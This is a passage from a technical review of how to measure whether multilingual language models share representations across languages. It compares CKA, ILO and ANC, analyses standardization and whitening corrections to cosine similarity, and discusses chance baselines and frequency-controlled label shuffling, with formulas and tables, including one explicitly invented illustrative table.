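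Holmström and colleagues computed rank correlations between each measure and the transfer score. As checks, they held model size constant and tested each task separately with a correction for multiple tests. They also shuffled the transfer scores within families to see whether a measure could rank models of the same family, and repeated the analysis without OPT.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | With size held constant | Tasks passed | Within families | Without OPT |
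|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | *p* = 0.014 | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | *p* = 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | *p* = 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | *p* = 0.93 | 0.11 |

Only ILO passed every check. ANC's correlation comes mainly from differences between families, which also differ in training data and design.

CKA's failure needs more explanation. Holmström and colleagues attribute it to the direction that all activations have in common, but they subtracted each coordinate's mean before computing CKA, which removes a common offset. Uneven variance is a better explanation, at least for the models with two dominant components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. In the simplest case, two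 languages vary along the same components, with variance $\lambda_i$ along component *i*, and the values for a sentence and its translation have correlation $r_i$ there. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\, r_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose one component holds 90% of the variance and a hundred others hold 0.1% each. The first has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, and the others have a combined weight of 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001. CKA is therefore above 0.999 if the languages agree only along the first component, and about 0.0001 if they agree along all the others but not the first. ANC avoids this imbalance because a correlation doesn't depend on a coordinate's scale, so an outlier dimension counts no more than any other.

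CKA also did badly in encoders, which Holmström and colleagues did not study. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran 816 transfer experiments with three models for African languages. CKA's average correlation with transfer was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the plain cosine between translations. Subtracting the average cosine of all sentence pairs raised the cosine's correlation to 0.41. The share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation had a correlation of 0.40. None of the measures worked well for sentiment, where there were only 30 language pairs per model.

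Idris and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with correlations across models. For one task, the corrected cosine correlated positively with transfer within each of three models, at 0.37 to 0.60, but the correlation was −0.18 when they pooled the models. The model with the highest corrected cosines happened to be the weakest at the task. Holmström and colleagues' figure of 0.90 is also a pooled correlation, so the check within families is the most important of their four. The ranking by ILO matched the ranking by transfer score exactly for the OPT and Qwen3 models and almost exactly for the BLOOM models, but in XGLM the correlation was −0.10. XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO in that family and the highest transfer score.

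Within a single model, ILO's lead over ANC disappears. When Holmström and colleagues correlated each language's score with its transfer results, the median correlation was 0.68 for ILO and 0.77 for ANC with English. Even CKA with English reached 0.47. A researcher who wants to know which languages share the most with English in a given model has no clear reason to prefer ILO.

### Anisotropic models that transfer well

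The two model families with the best transfer, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, are also among the most anisotropic. This is strong evidence that anisotropy itself neither prevents cross-lingual sharing nor shows that sharing is absent. Anisotropy does not indicate sharing either, since OPT-6.7B has the same mean random cosine as Qwen3-8B but much worse transfer.

ILO seems to be largely unaffected by the common offset. Subtracting the average activation before looking up neighbours changed ILO by at most 0.010 in any of the 21 models. A version of ILO that uses sentence averages instead of tokens changed by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models, although it predicted transfer about equally well (0.93). Subtracting the average leaves the two dominant components in place, so deleting them and recomputing ILO would be a more demanding test.

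*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) avoids absolute cosines. It gives a sentence a score of 1 if its cosine with its English translation is higher than the cosine of either sentence with any other sentence in the set, and 0 otherwise. With 100 sentences, the chance of scoring 1 at random is about 1 in 199. Across nine models, a language's average score had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the model's performance in that language. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) corrects the cosine instead, because unrelated questions had cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. It subtracts this baseline and divides by one minus the baseline, so with a baseline of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5.

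All these comparisons rely on performance in other languages, which is an imperfect measure of sharing. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained XLM-R to bring translated sentences closer together. Topic classification in other languages improved by 10 to 15 percentage points if they then trained only a final classification layer on English, but hardly changed if they trained the whole model. Holmström and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models. Cosines were little help in predicting these results. Spanish and English sentences already had a cosine of about 0.98 in XLM-R before the extra training, and most of the increases from it were below 0.02.

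Wilie and colleagues come closer to a causal test. When they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems in one language, ILO fell in the early layers and the models got worse in other languages. Freezing the early layers prevented the fall in ILO and improved results in those languages. Freezing may also help for other reasons, but these results fit the view that ILO measures something models use.

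### What carries over to concept directions

Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the main measure of sharing. They also recommend reporting two diagnostics with any geometric score: the mean cosine of random activations and the number of components that hold 98% of the variance. The mean cosine alone would not distinguish OPT-6.7B from Qwen3-8B.

Their study compares whole activations, which combine a word's meaning with its grammar, position and language, so it provides indirect evidence about single concept directions. The number of components is the more relevant of the two diagnostics for directions, because subtracting one average from another removes a common offset but not uneven variance.

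Ranking works well for sentences and could also be adapted to directions. A researcher could estimate directions for 20 concepts in English and French, then count how often a concept's two directions are closer to each other than either is to any other concept's direction in the other language. By Kargaran and colleagues' formula, a concept would pass this test by chance 1 time in 39.

But ranking protects directions less than it protects sentences, because the gap in word frequency that can inflate a cosine may differ between concepts and be similar across languages. For example, the English and French lists for sentiment could have the same gap while the lists for tense have a different one. The two sentiment directions might then rank as each other's closest match because of word frequency.

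## Whether rescaling the dimensions recovers the true similarity

If a few large coordinates cause a high cosine, the natural remedy is to shrink them and measure again. Researchers shrink them in several ways, which can give very different cosines for the same pair of directions.

### What each correction does to a concept direction

The corrections use a large sample of activations. Let *m* be the sample's mean, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of coordinate *k*, and *C* the covariance matrix. The principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of *C* in order of decreasing variance.

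| Correction | Activation *h* becomes | Concept direction *v* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | $h-m$ | $v$ |
| Standardization | $(h_k-m_k)/\sigma_k$ in each coordinate | $v_k/\sigma_k$ in each coordinate |
| Deleting outlier dimensions | *h* with the chosen coordinates set to 0 | *v* with the same coordinates set to 0 |
| Removing the top *D* principal components | $(h-m)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(h-m)\big)u_i$ | $v-\sum_{i=1}^{D}(u_i\cdot v)\,u_i$ |
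| Whitening | $C^{-1/2}(h-m)$ | $C^{-1/2}v$ |

Centring leaves a difference of means unchanged, as shown earlier, and the mean drops out of the other corrections for the same reason. For standardization, the subtraction gives

$$\frac{\mu_k^{+}-m_k}{\sigma_k}-\frac{\mu_k^{-}-m_k}{\sigma_k}=\frac{\mu_k^{+}-\mu_k^{-}}{\sigma_k}=\frac{v_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Standardization therefore only divides each coordinate of the direction by its standard deviation. The result is how many standard deviations apart the two sets are in that coordinate.

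Whitening does the same along the axes of *C* instead of the model's own coordinates. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, write it as

$$C=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad C^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

where the columns of *U* are the axes and Λ holds the variances along them. The formula rotates a vector onto the axes, divides by the standard deviation along each one, and rotates back.

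Standardization and whitening differ most when many coordinates vary together. Suppose 50 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, all rise and fall with word frequency. Standardization leaves them as they are, so frequency counts 50 times as much as a feature recorded in a single coordinate. Whitening finds their shared axis, which has a variance of 50, and reduces that variance to 1. In a model like mBERT, where word frequency shapes the activations without any dominant coordinate, standardization would probably do little to reduce the effect of frequency.

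### The invented example after standardization

In the earlier example, two directions had a cosine of 0.90 only because both had 30 in one coordinate, while their other coordinates had a length of 10 and were unrelated. Suppose the large coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and each of the others has a standard deviation of 1. Standardization turns the 30 into 0.3 and leaves the rest alone:

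$$\cos=\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+10^2}=\frac{0.09}{100.09}\approx 0.001$$

In this example, if the other coordinates had a cosine of 0.5, standardization would give a corrected cosine of 0.50, recovering the similarity that the large coordinate had hidden.

The outcome depends on how much the large coordinate varies, not on how large it is. The corrected cosine would be 0.08 with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 3. Standardization keeps a large weight on any coordinate in which the two sets differ by many standard deviations. This is desirable if the coordinate records sentiment, but not if it separates the sets by punctuation.

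The standard deviations should also come from the same kind of token as the direction. The coordinate in the earlier example, with a massive activation of 10,000 at one token in 30, has a standard deviation of about 1,800 across all tokens. Dividing by 1,800 nearly deletes the coordinate, even if it varies by only 1 at the adjectives used to estimate the direction.

### One scale for both languages

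Standardizing each language's directions with that language's own statistics can create or destroy similarity. Suppose the standard deviations in two coordinates are 1 and 10 for English, and 10 and 1 for French. If the English and French directions are both (1, 1), they become (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and their cosine drops from 1 to 0.20. If the English direction is (1, 10) and the French direction is (10, 1), both become (1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0.20 to 1.

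Testing whether the model uses the same direction in each language requires dividing both directions by the same numbers. Using a separate scale for each language instead tests whether the positive and negative sets differ by the same number of standard deviations in each.

Those numbers can come from one language or from both. English statistics alone do provide a common scale, but they leave a coordinate that varies widely only in French as large as before. Pooling equal amounts of English and French text has a different drawback, because the pooled variance includes the gap between the two languages' means:

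$$\sigma_k^2=\frac{\sigma_{k,\text{En}}^2+\sigma_{k,\text{Fr}}^2}{2}+\frac{(m_{k,\text{En}}-m_{k,\text{Fr}})^2}{4}$$

If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each of two languages but its means are 100 apart, the pooled standard deviation is about 50. Standardization would then shrink the coordinate about fiftyfold because its mean differs between languages, and this would also shrink any information it carries about sentiment. Standardizing with only the average variance within languages avoids this.

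### Tests against human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on 4,577 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and checked how well the cosines matched the ratings. Standardization worked best, improving the match in every layer of GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet and in all but the early layers of BERT. After standardization, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had found little sign of word meaning in the late layers.

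Removing the top seven principal components generally helped too, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For GPT-2, no other number of components made a significant difference. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

Centring alone brought substantial gains in most of the models. This limits what the results imply for concept directions, because centring does not change a difference of means. The final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet are more informative. One to three coordinates still determined the cosines there after centring, so the improvement from standardization must have come from rescaling.

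Ono and colleagues tested whitening on seven models, also in English. In the final layer of GPT-2, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on one set of word pairs. On sentence pairs, whitening also helped GPT-2, but it lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.84 to 0.79 in a version of BERT trained further to compare sentences.

Ono and colleagues then ran ten standard tests of association on each model. One test measures whether musical instruments are closer than weapons to pleasant words. Across the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 results lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the effect for instruments went from −0.87, the opposite of the expected direction, to 1.05. In a RoBERTa model further trained to compare sentences, it fell from 1.47 to 0.15. They conclude that uncorrected measurements can be wrong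 in either direction. Since people reliably find instruments more pleasant than weapons, the RoBERTa result suggests that whitened measurements can be wrong too.

### A scale taken from the model's vocabulary

The scale doesn't have to come from activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, take it from the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $g_y$ for each token *y* in the vocabulary. In its last step, a model computes the dot product of the final activation *h* with each of these vectors, and the probability that *y* comes next is

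$$P(y\mid h)\propto \exp(h^{\top}g_y)$$

These probabilities don't single out any particular geometry. If one multiplies all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix *A*, and all the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, every dot product stays the same:

$$(A^{-\top}h)^{\top}(A\,g_y)=h^{\top}g_y$$

However, the cosines between activations and the cosines between unembedding vectors do change. The model's predictions therefore give no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine to a rescaled one.

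Park and colleagues propose to choose the geometry by meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which all such concepts are perpendicular. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

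$$\langle g,g'\rangle_{\text{causal}}=g^{\top}C_U^{-1}g'$$

where $C_U$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening those vectors.

Multiplying the unembedding vectors by $C_U^{-1/2}$ requires multiplying the activations by $C_U^{1/2}$, which enlarges the high-variance axes instead of shrinking them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the same rule applies to linear classifiers, because their weights multiply activations. A researcher who divides a difference of means by $\sigma_k$ therefore has to multiply a classifier's weights by $\sigma_k$. The two kinds of vector need different corrections, even though people often compare them by cosine because both are lists of *d* numbers.

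### Carrying concepts from one language to another

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening with the unembedding covariance helps concept directions transfer between languages. They used 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four language pairs, and 27 concepts, including male versus female and several verb endings. They ran each word through the model by itself and computed differences of means in the final layer.

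For each pair of languages, they whitened each side with the covariance of that language's own tokens, fitted a rotation *Q* between the two whitened spaces, and then reversed the whitening on the target side:

$$\hat v_{\text{target}}=C_{\text{target}}^{1/2}\,Q^{\top}\,C_{\text{source}}^{-1/2}\,v_{\text{source}}$$

They scored this prediction by its cosine with the direction estimated in the target language, and compared it with a rotation fitted without whitening.

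Any improvement from whitening could come from the particular axes of the covariance matrix or simply from damping some axes relative to others. A control experiment replaced the real covariance matrices with fake ones that had the same variances along random axes. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time (*p* = 0.95). The average gain in cosine was 0.0009 with the real axes and 0.0010 with the random ones.

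Whitening has hardly any benefit, since it gives the better result half the time and adds 0.001 to the cosine. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit it does have to the damping of high-variance axes.

The result also doesn't show that rescaling fails to correct cosines between concept directions. Because the procedure reverses the whitening at the end, the score is an ordinary cosine, which large coordinates can still dominate. The whitening uses the variances of the unembedding vectors, which can vary widely along an axis where activations do not. The procedure is also an imperfect test of the causal inner product, because it multiplies activation differences by $C^{-1/2}$ where Park and colleagues' rule requires $C^{1/2}$. The researchers also sorted tokens into languages by script, which can hardly separate English from French.

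### Concept directions in low-variance axes

The same covariance matrices give some support to rescaling. Acharya and colleagues ordered the axes of the unembedding covariance from highest to lowest variance and added up each concept direction's squared length along them. On average, the axes needed to reach half of the squared length held 92.6% of the total variance, compared with 75.8% for random directions. Concept directions therefore lie mostly along axes with little variance. If the same is true of the axes of the activations, an ordinary cosine gives the most weight to the axes that matter least for the concept. Holmström and colleagues' finding that language identity can be read outside the two dominant components of activations is consistent with this.

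Subtraction alone could produce such a pattern, because it cancels the high-variance components that paired words share. So Acharya and colleagues also took directions from sparse-autoencoder features in three models and from the weights of linear classifiers in two. Their score is 0 if a direction's squared length is distributed across the axes in proportion to their variance, and negative if it is weighted towards low-variance axes. The average score was negative for all three methods.

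But random directions also have negative scores, which makes the check with classifiers less convincing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers' directions scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175. On a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the classifiers performed at chance for 25 of the 27 concepts, and the researchers left them out.

In 14 of the 17 models, concept directions lie further towards the low-variance end than random directions do. The two Llama 3.2 models show almost no difference, and in OLMoE the random directions lie further towards that end (73.6%, compared with 62.0% for concept directions).

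Acharya and colleagues found that, in all four models they checked, differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words lean the opposite way, towards high-variance axes. They suggest that transformers rotate concepts into the low-variance axes during processing. Park and colleagues' theory may offer a simpler explanation. In that theory, the activation direction for a concept is $C_U^{-1}$ times its unembedding direction, and this multiplication alone shifts weight towards low-variance axes.

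Acharya and colleagues also steered five models with the part of each concept direction that lies in the top 10% of axes, and separately with the part in the bottom 10%. They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text.

| Model | Rise in perplexity, high-variance part | Rise in perplexity, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.6% | 2.9% |
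| Llama-3.1-8B | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | about 18,000% | about 59,000% |

The high-variance part did more damage in the Gemma model and both Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. The researchers chose which steering strengths to report after seeing the full results, and a rise of several hundred percent means the model is badly disrupted whichever part they add. The comparison is also about side effects, so it doesn't establish that the low-variance part changes the concept in the output, which would justify giving that part more weight in a cosine.

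The extra damage may arise partly because the high-variance axes carry more grammatical information. Part-of-speech classifiers did better on those axes in six of eight models on English text. They did worse on them in both Qwen2.5 models, and on Chinese text in both Qwen models tested. Rescaling might therefore make a cosine reflect meaning more and grammar less in one language, and do the reverse in another.

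### When whitening makes everything look unrelated

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to unembedding vectors, as Park and colleagues designed it to be used. In three models, they studied 28 contrasts between pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages, such as English versus French. They computed the direction for each contrast as the average difference between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common had nearly perpendicular directions, and the remaining overlaps tended to follow the relationships between the languages.

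This is compatible with the null result of Acharya and colleagues. They asked whether one concept can be carried from one language to another, whereas Marinov and colleagues asked whether different contrasts separate within one space.

Their results also show that irrelevant similarity can remain after the correction. Contrasts involving German overlapped with directions for capitalization because German capitalizes all nouns. Adding the language directions to activations raised the probability of words in the intended language but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

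Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a space with many dimensions can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops this into a general objection to the method. After whitening, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have a clearly negative cosine. So were categories made up of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and categories in an untrained unembedding matrix were nearly perpendicular too. This happens because whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors as far towards perpendicular as it can. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, it could make them exactly perpendicular, whatever they meant.

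Whitening can also reveal structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on an unwhitened unembedding matrix found no meaningful features. But if whitening makes even joy and sadness look unrelated, a low cosine after whitening is weak evidence that two directions have nothing in common. A high cosine is much stronger evidence that they are related, because whitening pushes cosines towards 0.

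### Noise and lost information

Rescaling can also lower a cosine by amplifying noise. Suppose a researcher estimates a direction from *n* independent examples in each set. The sampling error in coordinate *k* then has a variance of $2\sigma_k^2/n$. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ makes this 2/*n* in every coordinate, so coordinates that barely vary contribute as much noise as all the others. Over *d* coordinates, the error has a squared length of about 2*d*/*n*. If the English and French directions are truly identical and have length *L* after standardization, the cosine between their estimates will be about

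$$\frac{L^2}{L^2+2d/n}$$

For *L* = 10, *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 150, that is 100/154.6, or 0.65. With 1,500 examples in each set, it is 0.95. A drop from 0.9 to 0.65 after standardization could therefore result solely from having too few examples. Repeating the split-half check of Said and colleagues on standardized directions would reveal this, because two halves of the English examples would also disagree.

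Whitening needs even more data, because it has to estimate the whole covariance matrix. A sample of 300 activations varies along at most 299 axes, so at least 3,797 of 4,096 axes have an estimated variance of zero, and whitening would have to divide by it. Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per model and added 0.001 to every variance so that dividing by tiny variances wouldn't produce enormous values. Some distortion remains even when the sample is much larger than the number of dimensions. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example with 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions, where the lengths of the whitened vectors had a standard deviation of 0.649 instead of the theoretical 0.707.

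A correction may also remove the concept itself. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five classification tasks, then did each task using only a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. On sentiment classification, this threshold gave 91.7% accuracy in GPT-2, compared with 91.8% for the whole model. In RoBERTa, the figures were 63.9% and 94.4%. Averaged over the tasks, the loss of accuracy ranged from about 3% in GPT-2 to 19% in RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

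Deleting the largest coordinate from that GPT-2 model would discard an almost complete sentiment classifier. Standardization is safer because it keeps the coordinate and weights it by how well it separates the two sets. But Rudman and colleagues studied models trained specifically for these tasks, and the training may have encoded the answer in a coordinate that was already large, so their results don't show that an outlier dimension carries sentiment in a general-purpose model.

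### Several similarities instead of one

All the corrections in the table are versions of one formula. If a correction multiplies every direction by a matrix *A*, the corrected cosine is

$$\cos_M(v,w)=\frac{v^{\top}Mw}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}\,\sqrt{w^{\top}Mw}},\qquad M=A^{\top}A$$

For the ordinary cosine, *M* is the identity matrix. For standardization, it is the diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_k^2$, and for whitening it is $C^{-1}$. Yao and colleagues stress that only rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines, so each of these matrices defines a different similarity. None of them is the true one without an independent reason to choose it, such as Park and colleagues' requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular.

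Yao and colleagues suggest judging a claim by how many transformations it holds under. A claim can't be required to hold under all of them, because for any two directions that aren't exactly parallel or opposite, some invertible matrix makes them perpendicular and another makes them almost identical. A more realistic standard is to choose a few corrections before looking at the results, such as deleting the largest coordinate and standardizing by the average variance within languages, and to report the cosine under each.

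By this standard, the negation directions in Gemma-3-4B are similar across languages but not nearly identical, since their average cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.64 without the dominant coordinate. If a cosine instead fell from 0.90 to 0.001 under standardization, the original similarity would have come almost entirely from the scale of a few coordinates, provided that noise did not explain the fall. Noise could be ruled out if, after standardization, the directions computed from two halves of the examples still agreed closely within both English and French.

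## How much similarity to expect by chance

Whichever correction a researcher applies, a cosine is hard to judge without knowing the cosines between unrelated directions in the same model. The 1/√*d* rule estimates their typical size when variance is spread evenly across dimensions, and researchers use it to set thresholds. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for example, uses 768-dimensional vectors and treats three times 1/√768, or about 0.108, as the upper limit for chance similarity. When a few dimensions carry most of the variance, unrelated directions can have cosines far above that limit.

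### The chance cosine when variance is uneven

Let *a* and *b* be independent random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix *S*. Rotate the space so that its axes are the principal components of *S*, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_d$. The dot product is the sum of the terms $a_i b_i$. Each term averages zero, its square averages $\lambda_i^2$, and different terms are uncorrelated, so

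$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a\cdot b)^2\big]=\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$$

The squared length of each vector averages $\sum_i\lambda_i$, which is the trace of *S*. Dividing the typical dot product by the typical squared length gives

$$\text{typical cosine}\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(S)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}$$

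$d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. It equals *d* when all *d* variances are equal, in which case the old rule holds, and 1 when one axis carries all the variance. An effective dimension of 100 gives a typical chance cosine of 0.1, and one of 4 gives about 0.5.

A single axis with a large variance is enough to bring the effective dimension that low. If 4,095 axes each have a variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 4,097, about half the total, the effective dimension is 8,192² / (4,097² + 4,095), or about 4.

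*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), which derives the formula for a problem in quantum machine learning, warns that the approximation needs an effective dimension well above 1. Otherwise, the vectors' lengths vary too much to be replaced by their average. The estimate of 0.5 is exact for four equal axes and no others, but an exact calculation for one large axis among 4,096 gives 0.34, which is still over 20 times what the 1/√*d* rule predicts. At low effective dimensions, drawing random vectors with covariance *S* and measuring their cosines is therefore safer than using the formula.

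English and French may have different covariance matrices, in which case the typical cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_{\text{En}}S_{\text{Fr}})}{\mathrm{tr}(S_{\text{En}})\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{\text{Fr}})}}$$

If one axis holds half the variance in each language, the chance cosine between languages is 0.5 when they share that axis and 0.014 when their axes are perpendicular. Uneven variance raises the chance cosine only to the extent that the same axes dominate in both languages, as the largest coordinates do in XLM-R.

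The covariance matrix has to describe directions rather than activations in general. If a researcher splits one list of words at random into two sets, the difference between the sets' average activations has the same covariance as the words' activations, apart from a scale factor that cancels. The activations should come from the same words and token positions as the directions, since including first tokens can make the effective dimension look close to 1. The sample should also be large. With only 100 activations from a space where all 4,096 dimensions are used equally, the estimated effective dimension is about 98, which would put the chance cosine at 0.10 instead of 0.016. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) is about this problem.

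Sets chosen for their meaning may not differ in the way random sets do, so cosines between real concept directions are a better guide. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports them for 500 concepts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has 5,376 dimensions. Each direction is the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average for 100 other words. The cosines between concepts averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. The 1/√*d* rule predicts 0.014, about a twentieth of the measured standard deviation. The measured values correspond to an effective dimension of about 12.5. If the cosines follow a bell curve, nearly nine in ten pairs of different concepts would have a cosine greater in magnitude than three times 1/√*d*.

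Some of this spread reflects real relationships, because many of the 500 concepts belong to the same categories. The average near zero doesn't show that most pairs have cosines near zero, since half could be at 0.9 and the other half at −0.9. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that vectors with a mean of zero have an average cosine of 0 whatever the shape of their distribution.

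### What each null baseline removes

A formula for random vectors accounts only for uneven variance. Other null baselines use the real words or the real directions, and each controls for a different source of similarity.

| Baseline | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The number of dimensions | Everything else |
| Random vectors with matched covariance | Uneven variance | Any difference between sets of words |
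| Shuffled labels, directions refitted | The words, their activations and the sample size | Differences in meaning, frequency and length between the sets |
| Shuffled concept pairings | The real directions, with any artefact that all concepts share | The match between each concept and itself, with any artefact peculiar to that concept |
| Unrelated concepts, extracted in the same way | The method's artefacts, including the frequency gap if the researcher matches it | The shared meaning |

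Random vectors are the easiest baseline to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that removing a concept direction from the activations reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept about 2,500 times as much as removing a random direction did. The paper notes that the random baseline "measures dimensionality rather than concept structure". Random directions are more useful as a control in steering.

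Random vectors are more like real ones when their covariance matches. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses covariance-matched random vectors to test how sensitive the model is to changes in its activations, and describes a flaw in an earlier version of this baseline. Each direction in that version ran from the original activation to a random one, so it contained the negative of the original. Subtracting one neutral average from two different concepts causes the same kind of problem, because both directions then contain the negative of that average.

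A stricter test is to shuffle the words' positive and negative labels separately in each language, then estimate both directions again and record their cosine. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of shuffled cosines at least as high as the observed one gives a *p*-value. The shuffled directions come from real activations, so uneven variance and sampling noise affect them too. But a low *p*-value shows only that the labels are related to something the two languages share, which need not be the concept.

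### Label shuffling does not rule out word frequency

If positive words are more frequent than negative ones, shuffling the labels removes the frequency gap along with the difference in meaning. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) states more generally that standard shuffling breaks the labels' association with both the confounder and the data.

The earlier invented example shows how misleading this can be. There, a frequency gap of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale put 30 in one coordinate of both directions and raised their cosine to 0.90, although the rest of each direction, with a length of 10, was unrelated. Now suppose that each set contains 200 words, that the base-10 logarithms of their frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1. After shuffling, the typical frequency gap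 is

$$0.8\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{200}}=0.08$$

instead of 0.5, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The coordinate is then typically around 5 in size. The shuffled cosines are spread around zero, with a typical size of roughly 0.3, and practically never reach 0.90. The test would report *p* < 0.001 for a similarity that comes entirely from frequency.

The remedy is to shuffle only among words of similar frequency. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) proposes such restricted shuffling for medical data. If gender is the confounder, the researcher shuffles the women's labels among themselves and the men's labels among themselves. This preserves the labels' association with gender but removes any direct association with the data.

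For sentiment, one would sort the words into frequency bands, say by factors of two, and shuffle the labels "positive" and "negative" within each band. Each band keeps the same number of positive words, so the overall frequency gap between positive and negative words hardly changes. In the example, the shuffled directions still have a value of 30 in the large coordinate, while sampling noise gives the other coordinates a combined length of about 6.4. The cosine between shuffled directions averages 900/941, about 0.96, so the observed 0.90 is no longer unusually high.

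Restricted shuffling controls only for the variables used to define the bands, so token count and length would need bands as well. Wide bands leave a frequency gap inside each band, and a band with only positive words contributes nothing. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves that the average of the restricted shuffles is an unbiased estimate of the confounder's contribution only under a particular condition on how the variables are related.

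A comparison using unrelated concepts with the same frequency gap serves the same purpose without shuffling. The researcher could split French nouns for tools and kitchenware into two groups, one three times as common as the other, and compare the direction between the groups with the English sentiment direction. If the cosine similarity is also about 0.90, frequency is the likely cause.

### Matched and mismatched concepts

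With several concepts, a researcher can compare every English direction with every French one. In this invented table, rows are English directions and columns are French ones.

| | Sentiment | Tense | Number | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| **Tense** | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| **Number** | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| **Formality** | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

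The four matched pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.95 and the twelve mismatched pairs average 0.90, so most of the similarity between the two sentiment directions is not specific to sentiment.

The gap of 0.05 may still be meaningful. If a component common to all the directions explains the 0.90 and the rest of each direction is unrelated to the other concepts, the earlier formula for one large coordinate gives

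$$0.95=0.90+(1-0.90)\,r,\qquad r=0.5$$

Without the common component, the matched directions would have a cosine of about 0.5, which is moderate similarity rather than near identity.

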